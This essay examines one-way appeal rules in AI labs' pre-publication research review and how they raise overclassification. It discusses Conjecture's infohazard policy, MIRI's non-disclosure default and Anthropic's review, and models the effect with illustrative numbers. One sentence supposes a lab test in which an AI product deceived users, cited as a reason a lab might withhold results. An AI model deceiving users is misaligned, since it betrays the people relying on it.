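# One-way appeals in AI research review and the risk of overclassification

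## What a one-way appeal rule is

A *one-way appeal rule* lets people challenge a decision to publish research and get it reversed, but doesn't let anyone challenge a decision to withhold it, even if the reviewers made a mistake. Such a rule can apply where an organisation reviews its scientists' work before publication, as many that do AI research now do. Elsewhere in computer science, researchers usually post a paper online as soon as they finish it and debate it afterwards. Reviewers withhold some papers because a result might help somebody build a dangerous system, and others for more ordinary business reasons.

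### One paper, from draft to publication

Suppose an interpretability team, which studies how trained models work by looking inside them, writes a paper about a regularity it found in how a language model keeps track of long texts. A lab might hesitate to publish even this kind of paper, because work that explains models can end up helping people build stronger ones. In 2023, for example, researchers at Stanford released Hyena, an architecture meant to rival the transformer (the design behind most language models) on very long inputs with much less computation, and they credited progress in interpretability with making it possible.

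The team submits the draft. In the *first review*, a reviewer or a small committee compares the paper with the lab's standard for release and either clears it or withholds it. A reviewer who asks for cuts clears part of the paper and withholds the rest. People then have a period in which to object. For example, a colleague in security might think the reviewer missed something and ask for a second look. If no objection succeeds, a cleared paper is released, and nobody can recall it after that.

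The two kinds of appeal rule part ways at the objection stage.

| Outcome of the first review | One-way appeal rule | Two-way appeal rule |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer clears the paper | Someone can object, and a second review can stop it | Someone can object, and a second review can stop it |
| The reviewer withholds the paper | No further step | The team can object, and a second review can release it |

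The one-way rule removes only the second review of a withheld paper. If the first reviewer mistook the interpretability result for a method of faster training, the mistake stands. A cleared paper can still go to a second reviewer who may make the same kind of mistake, so the remaining appeals can add to the number of wrongly withheld papers.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), a proposal for how the field should handle evidence and secrecy, includes the missing step, a second review of contested restrictions. A new committee conducts the review, and at least half of its members must have had no part in the original decision. The committee members put their names in the publication and sign a public log. If the case for secrecy lacks any required element, that alone is a reason to refuse the restriction.

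Even under a pure one-way rule, a withheld paper can still be released. The team can rewrite it and submit it as a new paper, lobby a senior manager, or wait until a rival group publishes the same finding and secrecy no longer matters. These are not appeals, because no one is required to respond.

### What counts as a mistake

It is more useful to use the organisation's own standard to judge whether a paper was *wrongly withheld*, because people disagree so much about how dangerous AI research is that some would count every withheld paper as an error and others none. *Overclassification*, a term from government secrecy, means withholding information that the organisation's own standard would allow it to release. Suppose a lab has decided to withhold anything that would cut the cost of training a leading model by a tenth or more. Withholding a trick that saves one per cent is overclassification,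 even if an outsider disagrees with the threshold. Publishing a trick that saves a third is the opposite mistake, a *wrongly released* paper.

The definition works poorly when the standard is very broad. If a lab's rule is to withhold whatever might conceivably matter, then a harmless paper that briefly looked worrying counts as correctly withheld, and the lab can report almost no overclassification while withholding many harmless papers. A fairer test is what a careful reviewer with all the facts would decide under the same standard. A second review roughly provides that test, but under a one-way rule only papers that the first reviewer cleared get one.

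### Three grounds for withholding

The first ground is that a finding is an *infohazard*, which is true information whose spread could cause harm. In AI labs, the word usually refers to a finding that would speed up dangerous capabilities.

Commercial advantage is a separate concern, because a better training method is worth money for as long as competitors lack it. This concern extends beyond a company's own papers. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading AI companies, have wanted a large say in what outside testers of their models publish, for fear of giving away trade secrets.

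A lab may also want to withhold a result to protect its reputation. For example, it may prefer that nobody read about a test in which its product deceived users, even though publishing the result would endanger no one and users would probably want to know.

These grounds need separating because the usual defence of a one-way rule rests on irreversible harm. Publishing a shortcut to a dangerous system cannot be undone, whereas a company can often recover from lost sales or bad press. One paper can raise more than one ground. A method that trains networks faster is both an infohazard and a trade secret, and an outsider who sees only that the paper never appeared cannot tell which ground led to the decision. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* warns that without a proper procedure, an exception for infohazards can become a cover for selective secrecy.

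### Conjecture's policy of 2022

The fullest published example of a lab's rules is Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022). Conjecture is an AI safety company that Connor Leahy co-founded in March 2022 and led as chief executive. It published the policy four months later, partly so that others could hold the company to account.

Conjecture limited the policy to direct infohazards about the capabilities of AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning systems with broadly human-level ability) and expressly excluded public relations and reputation. Three of its five examples are leaking code, a technique or a theory that makes networks train faster. The other two are less obvious. They are letting outsiders learn that the company has used a technique of this kind from the published literature, or even that it is interested in one, because that draws attention to the technique.

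Every project gets one of three labels. Only people on a written list may know about a *secret* project. *Private* information can go to a looser group, such as the whole company or a friendly lab, and *public* information to anyone. Conjecture justified the lists by calculating that if each of 30 people has a 99% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all 30 do is 74%. At 90% each, it is 4%.

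Conjecture's policy favors secrecy from a project's first day. Anyone can ask the company's infohazard coordinator, who was Leahy himself, to start a project as secret. He accepts by default, and the burden of proof is on him if he wants to refuse. Staff should also start a new project as secret if it seems it could conceivably advance capabilities. Because secrets are harder to keep the more of them there are, Conjecture preferred to make whole projects secret rather than single findings, and it openly accepted that this would keep more material secret than necessary.

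Every member of a project and the coordinator must agree to move it from secret to private. To make private information public, every member must agree and a strong majority of trusted outsiders must approve. Conjecture mentioned the alignment researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, Evan Hubinger and John Wentworth as possible outsiders, but it was still asking people when it published the rules. The rules include no direct move from secret to public, so a secret result apparently has to pass both tests.

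Tightening restrictions on an existing project is easier, but whoever proposes making a private or public project secret has the burden of proof and needs the agreement of the coordinator and, in most cases, the project lead. Conjecture reserved this step for particularly sensitive information and worried that suddenly going silent would attract the attention it was trying to avoid.

The policy differs from a pure one-way rule in that anyone can propose opening a project, with no limit on repeat attempts, and the project opens if everybody agrees. But when people disagree, the coordinator and the project lead can make a project secret over the objections of everyone else who works on it, while a single member can block its release. The policy is therefore two-way for uncontested changes but works just like a one-way rule for contested ones, which are the cases appeals exist for.

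Conjecture's arithmetic about leaks also applies to consent. Suppose a result is harmless and each of ten project members has a 95% chance of agreeing to release it. If they decide independently, all ten agree about 60% of the time. The true figure would probably be higher because colleagues talk to each other, but unanimity is hard to reach even among people who mostly want to publish.

The policy also gives a blocked researcher nobody to appeal to. If one member of a secret project objects to letting a new person in, the coordinator can overrule the objection, but Conjecture set out no equivalent for changing a project's label. The outside advisers must also approve a release, but they can't reverse a refusal. Members can agree in writing to *whitelist* particular facts from a secret project, which lets those facts be shared as private information. This is useful, but it also requires the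 agreement of the people who know the secret.

At a quarterly review, the whole company would discuss how the policy was working, and project leads could check that access lists and whitelists were up to date. Somebody might well notice then that a project no longer needed to be secret. But nobody had a duty to reconsider each secret project, and labels did not expire automatically each quarter.

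One reader complained that, apart from its five examples, the document described only a process and left project leads and the coordinator to judge which ideas to treat as infohazards, and why. The complaint seems fair, and it bears on overclassification because, without a written test for what is dangerous enough to keep secret, it is hard for anyone inside or outside the company to count the secrets that don't meet it.

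Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy* (2022), the version that stayed on the company's website for years, kept the same rules for changing labels. It listed the coordinator's successors by job title and removed the names of possible outside advisers, although a reference to the list of "Trusted Sources" remains further down. In March 2026 Leahy announced that the Conjecture project was ending and that he was joining ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risk of extinction from AI. The policy is now effectively defunct, but staff may still be bound to secrecy with no way to be released. Conjecture asked them to sign nondisclosure agreements that repeated the policy, and release depends on a coordinator and complete project teams, which a closing company is unlikely to have. It is unclear whether those agreements still bind anyone. While the policy was in force, Conjecture reported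 plenty of verbal support from others but no public commitment to anything similar.

### Non-disclosure as the starting point

An organisation can get much the same result without an appeal rule by keeping research internal by default. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that works on the theory of making advanced AI safe, did this in 2018. In *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, its executive director, Nate Soares (2018), announced that most results would stay internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because of a specific expected benefit to safety. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* described MIRI as the first AI research organisation to stop publishing all its findings openly.

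Under this arrangement, most results are never reviewed, so there is no decision to appeal. Even a harmless result normally needs a positive reason for release. So by MIRI's own standard, a harmless finding that stays in its files for ten years is not overclassified, though a lab that publishes by default would say it should have been published.

One of Soares's reasons was danger. He expected some insights about safe AI to resemble interval arithmetic, which bounds the rounding errors in a computation but doesn't make computers faster. Others might resemble probability theory, which cannot sort pictures of cats by itself but was central to discovering methods that can. He thought it very hard to tell in advance which kind an insight would be, so he favoured a delay, possibly a very long one.

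He also reported that researchers who knew their ideas might become public were flinching away from whole areas of thought, and that they said they could think more freely at closed retreats. Soares explained in a footnote that ideas from a closed retreat would leave the room, if ever, only after "some lengthy and irritating bureaucratic process" and with everyone's active support. That is close to Conjecture's unanimity rule.

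Another reason for withholding work, outside the three grounds, is that explaining half-formed ideas takes time, and Soares doubted that many outsiders would gain much from them. Some of what MIRI withheld was work that nobody had written up.

Soares expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit, raise money and get criticism from outsiders, and late release would give other researchers less time to build on its results and make them more likely to duplicate the work. MIRI's *2018 in review*, published in May 2019, still described non-disclosure by default as the policy for its research overall.

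### What the large labs have published

Anthropic has disclosed a little about how it decides which research to publish. In 2023 a reader publicly asked the company where it drew the line, pointing to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Anthropic regarded this as safety research, but it also made the company's products better. The company replied that it considers no research area "blanket safe to publish". It decides case by case, weighing the expected benefit to safety against the risk of speeding up capabilities, and it has a formal infohazard review for difficult cases. It thought it would be irresponsible to discuss in detail what it regards as safe to publish.

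The 2023 reply describes the test that Anthropic applies and confirms that hard cases get extra scrutiny. It leaves out who sits on the formal review, who can send a paper there, and whether authors can ask for one after a refusal. The reply is therefore consistent with something close to a one-way rule, where only a doubtful clearance can trigger the formal review, and with a two-way rule, where authors can trigger it too.

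Anthropic's longer public documents don't settle the question. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a framework for managing the risks of its models, has a section on publication and redactions, but that section covers risk reports, not research papers. OpenAI stated in its charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its traditional publishing, but the charter gives no procedure for deciding what to publish.

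No major AI lab has published its appeal rule. When a lab blocks a paper, the scientist who wrote it may know whether there is anyone to appeal to, but outsiders do not.

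## How the rule changes the number of papers withheld

Nobody outside the labs can count the papers they withhold, so the only way to see how a one-way rule changes that number is to build a small model. All the figures in the model below are illustrative guesses. A few of its conclusions hold for almost any figures, and it is fairly easy to see which guess each of the others depends on.

### A model with two reviews

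Suppose a share *s* of a lab's papers are dangerous by the lab's own standard and the rest are safe. The first review withholds a safe paper with probability *a* and clears a dangerous one with probability *b*. Colleagues can then object to the papers it cleared. Objections stop a cleared safe paper with probability *c* and a cleared dangerous one with probability *d*. Both *c* and *d* account for the chance that nobody objects.

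A dangerous paper gets out only if the first reviewer and the appeal both miss it, which has probability b(1 − d). A safe paper gets stuck if the first reviewer refuses it, or if the first reviewer clears it and an appeal then stops it. The probability of that is a + (1 − a)c. So:

withheld share = s × (1 − b(1 − d)) + (1 − s) × (a + (1 − a)c)

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 papers, 50 are dangerous (s = 0.05). The first reviewer withholds 10% of the safe papers and clears 20% of the dangerous ones (a = 0.10, b = 0.20). Appeals stop 5% of the safe papers that reach them and 60% of the dangerous ones (c = 0.05, d = 0.60).

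The first review withholds 135 papers, of which 95 (70%) are safe. The reviewer judges nine in ten safe papers correctly, but there are nineteen safe papers for every dangerous one, so the safe papers withheld by mistake outnumber the dangerous ones. One-way appeals then catch six of the ten dangerous papers that the first review missed, but they also withhold another 43 safe ones.

For comparison, suppose authors can appeal when the first reviewer refuses a paper, and the second reviewer releases 70% of the wrongly withheld papers and, by mistake, 5% of the dangerous ones. Papers stopped by an objection remain withheld.

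| Out of 1,000 papers | Withheld in total | Wrongly withheld | Dangerous papers released |
|---|---|---|---|
| First review only | 135 | 95 | 10 |
| First review and one-way appeals | 184 | 138 | 4 |
| First review and two-way appeals | 115 | 71 | 6 |

One-way appeals can't lower the share of papers withheld, because they add s × b × d + (1 − s)(1 − a)c to it, and neither term can be negative. They also increase overclassification unless c is zero, meaning the second reviewers never stop a safe paper.

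In the example, though, the lack of appeals for release keeps more papers wrongly withheld than objections do. Objections account for 43 of the wrongly withheld papers, but appeals for release would have freed 67. With both kinds of appeal, the lab wrongly withholds 24 fewer papers and releases four fewer dangerous ones than with the first review alone.

### Two reviewers who disagree

The model is a variant of one that Sah and Stiglitz (1985) used in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* to compare economic systems. In their model, fallible reviewers screen good and bad projects and tell each other only whether they approve. In a *hierarchy*, a project goes ahead only if both of two reviewers approve it. In a *polyarchy*, one approval is enough. If each reviewer approves a good project with probability p, a hierarchy accepts it with probability p² and a polyarchy with probability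 p(2 − p). The same formulas apply to bad projects, with a lower p. Hierarchies therefore reject more good projects, and polyarchies accept more bad ones. A one-way rule is a hierarchy in which only some of the cleared papers reach the second reviewer.

Sah and Stiglitz give a way to choose between requiring one approval and requiring two. They suppose that both reviewers read every project, and consider only the projects on which the reviewers disagree. If those projects are worth accepting on average, one approval should be enough; otherwise, the organisation should require both.

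If two reviewers err independently at the rates above, they would disagree about 171 of the 950 safe papers and 16 of the 50 dangerous ones. Requiring both to approve would withhold all 187 papers. That is better than releasing them only if releasing a dangerous paper is at least 11 times as bad as withholding a safe one.

They also showed that an organisation can make its selection as accurate as it likes by alternating layers of hierarchy and polyarchy, provided its reviewers do better than chance. The cost of the reviews limits how many layers it can add.

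### The break-even ratio

Compared with two-way appeals, the one-way rule withholds two more dangerous papers and 67 more safe ones. The rule is therefore worthwhile only if wrongly releasing one dangerous paper does more harm than wrongly withholding about 33 safe ones. This number is the *break-even ratio*.

Letting people object to clearances stops six dangerous papers and 43 safe ones, or about 7 safe papers for each dangerous one. That ratio is much lower than the one for refusing authors an appeal. A lab that thinks a wrong release is 20 times as bad as a wrong refusal should therefore allow both objections to clearances and appeals for release. Refusing appeals makes sense only if a wrong release is more than 33 times as bad. Someone who thinks a wrong release can never be undone may well put the figure far above that.

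Jurists have long argued about a similar number in criminal law. In the United States and several other countries, a convicted defendant can appeal, but the prosecution cannot appeal an acquittal. *Why Pro-Defendant Criminal Procedure Might Hurt the Innocent* (Garoupa and Rizzolli, 2007) explains that the main justification is the balance between the two errors, since the rule corrects some wrongful convictions and leaves wrongful acquittals alone. The paper quotes the English jurist William Blackstone, who thought it better that ten guilty people go free than that one innocent person suffer, and Benjamin Franklin, who put the number at a hundred. The illustrative 33 falls between them. The comparison is loose, because courts accept wrongful acquittals to protect a person from the state, while here the lab is both the judge and the party that wants protection.

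The ratio of safe to dangerous papers freed on appeal depends on two things. The first is how well the second reviewer can tell the papers apart. In the example, an appeal is 14 times as likely to free a safe paper as a dangerous one (70% against 5%). The second is the mix of papers that the first review refused, which is 95 safe to 40 dangerous, or about 2.4 to 1. Multiplying the two gives about 33.

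The ratio depends heavily on the share of papers that are dangerous. If nothing else changes, it rises to about 173 when 1% of papers are dangerous and falls to 7 when 20% are.

Biology gives some idea of how rare dangerous papers can be. *Dual-use* research there means work that somebody could turn to harm. *One Study, Two Paths* describes a survey of 400 randomly chosen life-science journals, of which 155 replied. Only 5.8% of those journals had reviewed a dual-use study in the previous five years, so the share of papers must be far smaller. *COVID‐19 and the boundaries of open science and innovation* says that journals and reviewers hardly ever reject a submission on biosafety or biosecurity grounds. Neither finding proves that dangerous papers are rare, since editors won't find them without looking, and one editor in the survey had handled dual-use manuscripts without having heard the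 term. An AI lab may also be quite different, because much of its work aims to make models stronger, which is just what reviewers must worry about under its standard.

### How good is a second look?

The 14 is the least certain number in the example. In 2021 the organisers of NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, sent some submissions to two separate committees. According to *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023), one committee rejected 50.6% of the papers that the other accepted. The committees reached opposite decisions on 24 papers even though each committee was unanimous.

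If second reviewers of dangerous research were nearly that noisy, appeals would be much less useful. If they released half of the safe papers and a quarter of the dangerous ones, the break-even ratio would drop from 33 to under 5, and the one-way rule would look much more reasonable. However, the conference committees were picking the best papers for a limited programme, where many submissions lie close to the cut-off. "Would this help someone train a stronger model?" may have a clearer answer than "is this among the best?"

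Better evidence comes from disability insurance in the United States, where applicants can appeal if the government refuses them. NBER's *Errors in the Social Security Disability Award Process* (2011) summarises work by the economists Hugo Benitez-Silva, Moshe Buchinsky and John Rust, who compared the outcomes of applications made between 1992 and 1996 with applicants' own reports of whether they could work. The first stage refused 67% of disabled applicants and accepted 29% of those who were not disabled, so the model's rates of 10% and 20% assume more accurate reviewers than these. Judges who heard later appeals granted 59% of them. This cut disabled applicants' chance of being refused by ten percentage points without raising non-disabled applicants' chance of getting benefits, although some had suspected the judges of being too lenient.

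The claimants' own choices probably helped the judges, since 73% of disabled applicants appealed a first refusal and only 47% of the others did. Researchers with safe papers might also appeal more often than those with dangerous ones, because they know the work best. But an applicant who is able to work loses wages by waiting for a hearing, while a researcher with a dangerous paper loses none and still gains from publication. The study also relies on people describing their own health honestly, although the economists got very similar results when they treated both the self-reports and the official decisions as imperfect.

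A lab that insists on a one-way rule can recover some of the loss by making its first review more lenient. Funding agencies face the same problem when they screen research proposals, because a proposal that fails the screen never comes back, while reviewers can still reject a weak one that passes. *Recall, Risk, and Governance in Automated Proposal Screening for Research Funding* (2026) concludes that such a screen should aim above all to keep good proposals.

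Suppose the lab's first reviewer withholds only 2% of safe papers but clears 40% of dangerous ones. With the same one-way appeals, the lab wrongly withholds 66 papers instead of 138 and releases eight dangerous ones instead of four. The number of safe papers withheld is close to the two-way result, but the lab releases two more dangerous papers.

### Mistakes that leave no record

Under a one-way rule the lab also loses the easiest way of finding out how many papers it wrongly withholds. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a purely theoretical paper, makes the underlying point about social media platforms. When a platform restores a post after an appeal, it concedes that it was wrong to remove it. The number of wrong removals is therefore at least the number of reversals, however few users appeal and however untypical they are. In the paper's example, a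 platform that reverses 47,000 of a million removals cannot have met a target of at most 3% errors, unless more than 36% of those reversals were mistaken.

Among the 1,000 papers, appeals for release would free 67 safe papers and two dangerous ones. The lab would learn from its own files that about half of its 135 refusals were wrong. The true figure is 70%, but a minimum of half would already be alarming. Under the one-way rule, no refusal can be reversed, so the lack of reversals is no evidence that reviewers are doing well. The public log that *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes, with an entry for each restriction and the kind of material withheld, would let outsiders count the 184 withheld papers but not learn that 138 of them were safe.

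The lab does collect figures on the opposite mistake, clearing dangerous papers, but they are misleading. Its records show 49 clearances reversed on appeal, but 43 of those papers were safe, so the reversals make the first reviewers look more lax than they are. The legal scholar Kate Stith (1990) made a related argument about courts in *The Risk of Legal Error in Criminal Cases*, that when only one side can appeal, judges get a false idea of what a typical case looks like. Under a one-way rule, second reviewers would see only papers that somebody thinks are too dangerous to publish, and might reasonably conclude that the first reviewers need to be stricter.

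### A step or a drift

So far the one-way rule has raised the share of papers withheld once, from 135 per thousand to 184. If the lab writes another thousand papers next year and nothing else changes, it will withhold 184 of them. The total number withheld grows as long as no old papers are released, but the rate stays the same. The worry that secrecy feeds on itself is about a rate that climbs every year, which the one-way rule alone would not cause.

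Repeated challenges are one candidate. If colleagues can keep objecting until a paper comes out, and each round has a 5% chance of stopping a safe paper, then ten rounds stop 40% of the safe papers that the first review cleared. Most of the benefit comes early:

| Round of objections | Safe papers stopped | Dangerous papers stopped | Safe papers per dangerous one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43 | 6 | 7 |
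| 2 | 41 | 2.4 | 17 |
| 3 | 39 | 1.0 | 40 |
| 4 | 37 | 0.4 | 95 |
| 5 | 35 | 0.15 | 227 |

By the third round, the lab withholds more than the earlier figure of 33 safe papers for each dangerous one it catches, because hardly any dangerous papers are left to find. But the 40% figure holds only if each round is independent, and people tend to doubt the same papers repeatedly. If objectors only ever doubt 150 of the 855 cleared safe papers, ten rounds stop about 145 of them, or 17% of the 855.

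Objections also end when a paper is published, so the number of rounds depends on how long the paper waits. A lab that sets a short, fixed window therefore faces little risk. Even ten rounds would cause a larger one-time increase in the number of papers withheld, not a continuing rise, unless the window got longer every year.

Precedent could make first reviewers steadily stricter, if they learn from the papers that appeals stop and start refusing similar ones. Suppose *a* rises in each round by half the share of safe papers that appeals stopped, which is 0.5 × (1 − a) × c. After ten rounds, *a* has risen from 10% to 30%, and the lab wrongly withholds about 319 papers in a thousand. Nothing in the process lowers *a*, because no refusal is ever reversed. If appeals for release existed and set precedents with the same force, *a* would fall instead and settle at just under 7%.

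The law professor Jonathan Masur described this mechanism for US patents in *Patent Inflation* (2011). There the asymmetry favours the applicant. An inventor can appeal to a court, the Federal Circuit, if the Patent Office refuses an application, but there is normally nobody to appeal when the office grants a patent. The court upholds most refusals, which leaves the law unchanged. Occasionally an unusually generous panel of judges reverses one, which widens what counts as patentable. The office then loosens its own standard to match, so the next refusals are of applications that go beyond the new limit, and the court gets a chance to widen it again. This can happen even when most refusals are upheld, and Masur put the reversal rate at about 15% since the court's creation in 1982.

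He also listed things that slow this effect. A three-judge panel can't overrule an earlier panel, and lawsuits over patents already granted give the court some chances to narrow the law.

Lisa Larrimore Ouellette (2011), in *What Are the Sources of Patent Inflation?*, tested the idea and found little support for the drift. She read every published Federal Circuit ruling on patentability from five different years, 324 in all. Only 25 reversed or set aside a refusal, and later courts cited those 25 less than the other rulings. She also pointed out that the court's predecessor heard appeals only from refusals, so the asymmetry existed before the expansion Masur wanted to explain. She accepted the other half of his theory, that the patent office leans toward granting patents.

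In his reply, *Inflation Indicators*, Masur said Ouellette's findings were consistent with his theory, and he pointed to software and gene sequences, where reversed refusals had driven the expansion. After his reply, it is plausible that the ratchet works in particular fields, but Ouellette's count makes it hard to believe that it drives the law as a whole.

Disability insurance is a second case that counts against an automatic drift. Its appeals work only in favor of awarding benefits, so on the ratchet theory awards should have gradually increased. The Social Security Administration's *Annual Statistical Report on the Social Security Disability Insurance Program, 2024* shows that the share of applications that ended in an award after all appeals fell from 52.6% for people who applied in 1992 to 33.2% for those who applied in 2020. Many other things changed over those years, including who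 applied, so the fall is weak evidence about the effect of appeals. It does show that other factors can outweigh a one-way appeal rule.

A lab has fewer of the constraints that Masur described. Its reviewers are not bound by a body of published law, and outside lawsuits don't bring them the opposite kind of case. But if a lab's second reviewers don't explain their decisions, it may have few or no precedents, and then there is no particular reason for *a* to change.

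The number of papers withheld can also drift because researchers stop writing papers they expect the lab to refuse. Sah and Stiglitz noted that the mix of projects reaching an organisation depends partly on the odds of approval, because people consider those odds when choosing what to develop. Suppose researchers expect a refusal for 200 of the 950 safe papers, all on sensitive topics, and never write them. The lab then reviews 800 papers and withholds 155, which looks like an improvement on 184. But its readers now miss 309 safe papers, the 109 it wrongly withheld and the 200 that nobody wrote. If more researchers give up each year after seeing colleagues' papers withheld, that loss keeps growing while the official count of withheld papers falls.

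## The case for allowing appeals only toward restriction

A lab can accept that a one-way rule withholds more safe papers and still want the rule. It would argue that publication cannot be undone, that one over-optimistic person can do lasting damage, and that authors would overwhelm any appeal system open to them.

Conjecture has publicly made an argument close to this one. It wrote that its policy "leans conservative" because a leak could be catastrophic, and it reminded staff that nobody can take back public information. It thought that some infohazards would do little damage if they leaked and others a great deal, and that people usually can't tell which beforehand. It also acknowledged the downside of secrecy, roughly estimating that 99% of ideas are not solutions to anything and are only useful if people share them.

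### Waiting keeps the choice open

Economists worked out the argument from finality for land. Arrow and Fisher (1974) modeled such irreversible decisions in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Fisher (1997) restated their model in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*. An owner can develop a tract now or leave it alone. The owner cannot undo development, but one who waits can still develop next year, when the land's value as wilderness may be clearer. The extra value of keeping that choice is the *option value*. An owner who compares only the average benefits of developing and preserving ignores this value, and so develops too readily.

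The same reasoning applies to a paper. Suppose a paper has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and the lab will know after one year whether it is. If the paper is safe, publication is worth 10 units a year for two years. If it is dangerous, publication does 150 units of harm and no good.

| Decision today | If safe (90%) | If dangerous (10%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish | 20 | −150 | 3 |
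| Hold for a year, then decide | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Withhold for good | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Holding the paper is the best choice, with an option value of 6, the gap between holding and the next best choice. This is a good argument for caution, but it supports holding the paper, which a strict one-way rule doesn't allow. Under that rule the lab can only publish, which is worth 3, or withhold, which is worth 0. A reviewer who knows that a refusal is final should therefore clear this paper.

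Fisher stated that postponing a decision has value only if the decision maker learns something in the meantime and can still act on it. OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* similarly distinguishes waiting from permanent preservation. In its example of a forest that could become farmland, waiting is better than promising to preserve the forest forever, as long as the forest might turn out to be worth less than the farm.

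A withheld paper sometimes gets out informally. If q is the probability that the lab will reopen the file after a year, holding the paper has an expected value of 9q and publishing it has a value of 3, so holding is better only when q is above one third.

The gap widens for findings that stay useful longer. With the same 10% risk and yearly benefit, a one-year hold beats immediate publication if the possible harm is more than 90 units, however long the finding stays useful. Permanent refusal beats immediate publication only if the possible harm is more than 90 units for each year the finding would be useful, or 900 units over ten years.

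Option value does support letting colleagues object to a clearance, because an objection is useless once the paper is out.

A lab may also learn very little by waiting, since few people see a secret paper. The OECD chapter accepts that delay has no benefit if the ignorance can't be resolved. A lab in that position loses little by never reviewing its secret papers again. But an appeal brings in a fresh reader, who is a source of information.

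Waiting also causes permanent losses. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, pointed out that any loss is in a sense irreversible, because time runs one way. In the example, the 10 units that a safe paper would have earned in its first year are never recovered. A defender of secrecy can fairly answer that a catastrophe is a far greater loss than a year of research. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* calls for stronger evidence for a safety claim as the possible failure gets more severe and harder to reverse. Applied to publication, that principle would make release harder to win on appeal, but it gives no reason to refuse to hear the appeal.

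People sometimes change their minds about whether to keep research secret, as US government advisers did in 2012 over two bird flu papers. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium might set off a chain reaction and resolved to tell nobody. When war broke out he thought Germany was probably working on a bomb, so he told colleagues, which started the British bomb project. He later decided that he had overestimated the German threat. New facts can reverse the case for secrecy, but the person who acts on them can still be wrong.

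### When one optimist is enough

Rotblat's story comes from Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. They ask what happens when several well-meaning people can each do something alone that affects everybody. In one of their examples, scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create an airborne strain of the virus. Most think publishing would be too risky. One disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and soon the details are widely known.

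In their model, an action has a true value V, which nobody knows. Each person sees V plus a random error and acts if the result is positive. The errors follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so nobody is biased and nobody is selfish. If V is −1, one person has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking the action is good. If p is that chance, the probability that at least one of N people makes the mistake is

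1 − (1 − p)^N

which is about 50% for four people, 58% for five and 82% for ten. Bostrom and his co-authors call this the *unilateralist's curse*. The more people who can act alone, the more likely a bad action becomes.

An appeal system can recreate the unilateralist's curse inside a lab. If an author can take a refused paper from one reviewer to the next until somebody approves it, the most optimistic reviewer decides. Allowing appeals only toward restriction prevents this, which is probably the best argument for the rule.

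But when any one reviewer can stop a paper, the most pessimistic reviewer decides. Bostrom and colleagues call this *spoiling* and regard it as formally the same problem as the unilateralist's curse, with the sign reversed. The veto in the United Nations Security Council works the same way, since one permanent member can block a resolution that every other member supports.

Their model gives these results for five reviewers who judge independently and follow their own estimates:

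| Rule | Chance of releasing a harmful paper (V = −1) | Chance of withholding a good paper (V = +1) |
|---|---|---|
| Any one reviewer can release | 58% | 0.01% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 3% |
| Any one reviewer can stop | 0.01% | 58% |

Majority voting, the middle row, cuts both errors to 3%. People who cite the curse in favour of the one-way rule compare only the top and bottom rows. The bottom row makes sense only if releasing a harmful paper is so bad that cutting that error from 3% to almost zero justifies withholding more than half of the good papers.

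The 2016 paper proposes several remedies, none of which gives everyone a veto. People can pool what they know, though this is difficult when the information itself is the hazard. They can also leave the decision to an institution, a majority vote, or even one arbitrarily chosen person, such as the tallest one present, because a single person's errors don't consistently favor either side.

They can also take into account that their own choice matters only if everyone else chose differently. Suppose the true values of possible actions are themselves spread around zero with a standard deviation of 1. Then each of two people should act only if their estimate is above 0.54, and each of four only if it is above 1. By symmetry, when four colleagues can each veto a paper, each should veto only if they estimate its value at below −1. A mild worry isn't enough, because the veto matters only if the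 other three, who are just as well informed, would let the paper through.

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* takes this last remedy further, showing that if everybody reasons this way, the chance of publishing a harmful paper no longer climbs toward certainty as the group grows. It settles at a level that depends on how accurate people's judgments are and how sure they need to be before publishing. Majority voting still does far better.

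Real people fall somewhere in between. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen et al., 2024) reports eight experiments with 1,518 participants, including elected policymakers, doctors and AI researchers. Participants usually acted alone too often, as the curse predicts. But their dislike of being solely responsible for a bad outcome held them back when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high. An infohazard committee is small and its members know the stakes are high, so they are probably less prone to the curse than a whole research field is.

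Bostrom and colleagues concede that the world might not be better off if people in the past had always deferred to the group. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most of his colleagues with access presumably thought he shouldn't. They reply that successful mavericks may be easier to remember than failed ones, and that the unilateralist's curse may have usefully offset a strong pressure to conform. They suspect that this pressure has weakened in science since the Enlightenment, which would make the curse more dangerous now.

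*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* replies that conformity, loyalty and the punishment of dissenters still hold people back, and that anyone who wants inaction should point to specific harms. This seems right inside a company. Conjecture's staff faced dismissal for deliberately leaking a secret, so an employee who wanted to publish alone already had a strong reason not to.

### Who would appeal

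An author knows at once when the lab refuses a paper, and gains a publication if an appeal succeeds. The people a dangerous paper might hurt have probably never heard of it. If appeals were allowed in both directions, most would therefore be for release, and second reviewers would mostly hear good arguments for publishing.

Academic rewards may make this worse for the riskiest work. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) argues that the field rewards papers on attacking AI systems more than papers on protecting them.

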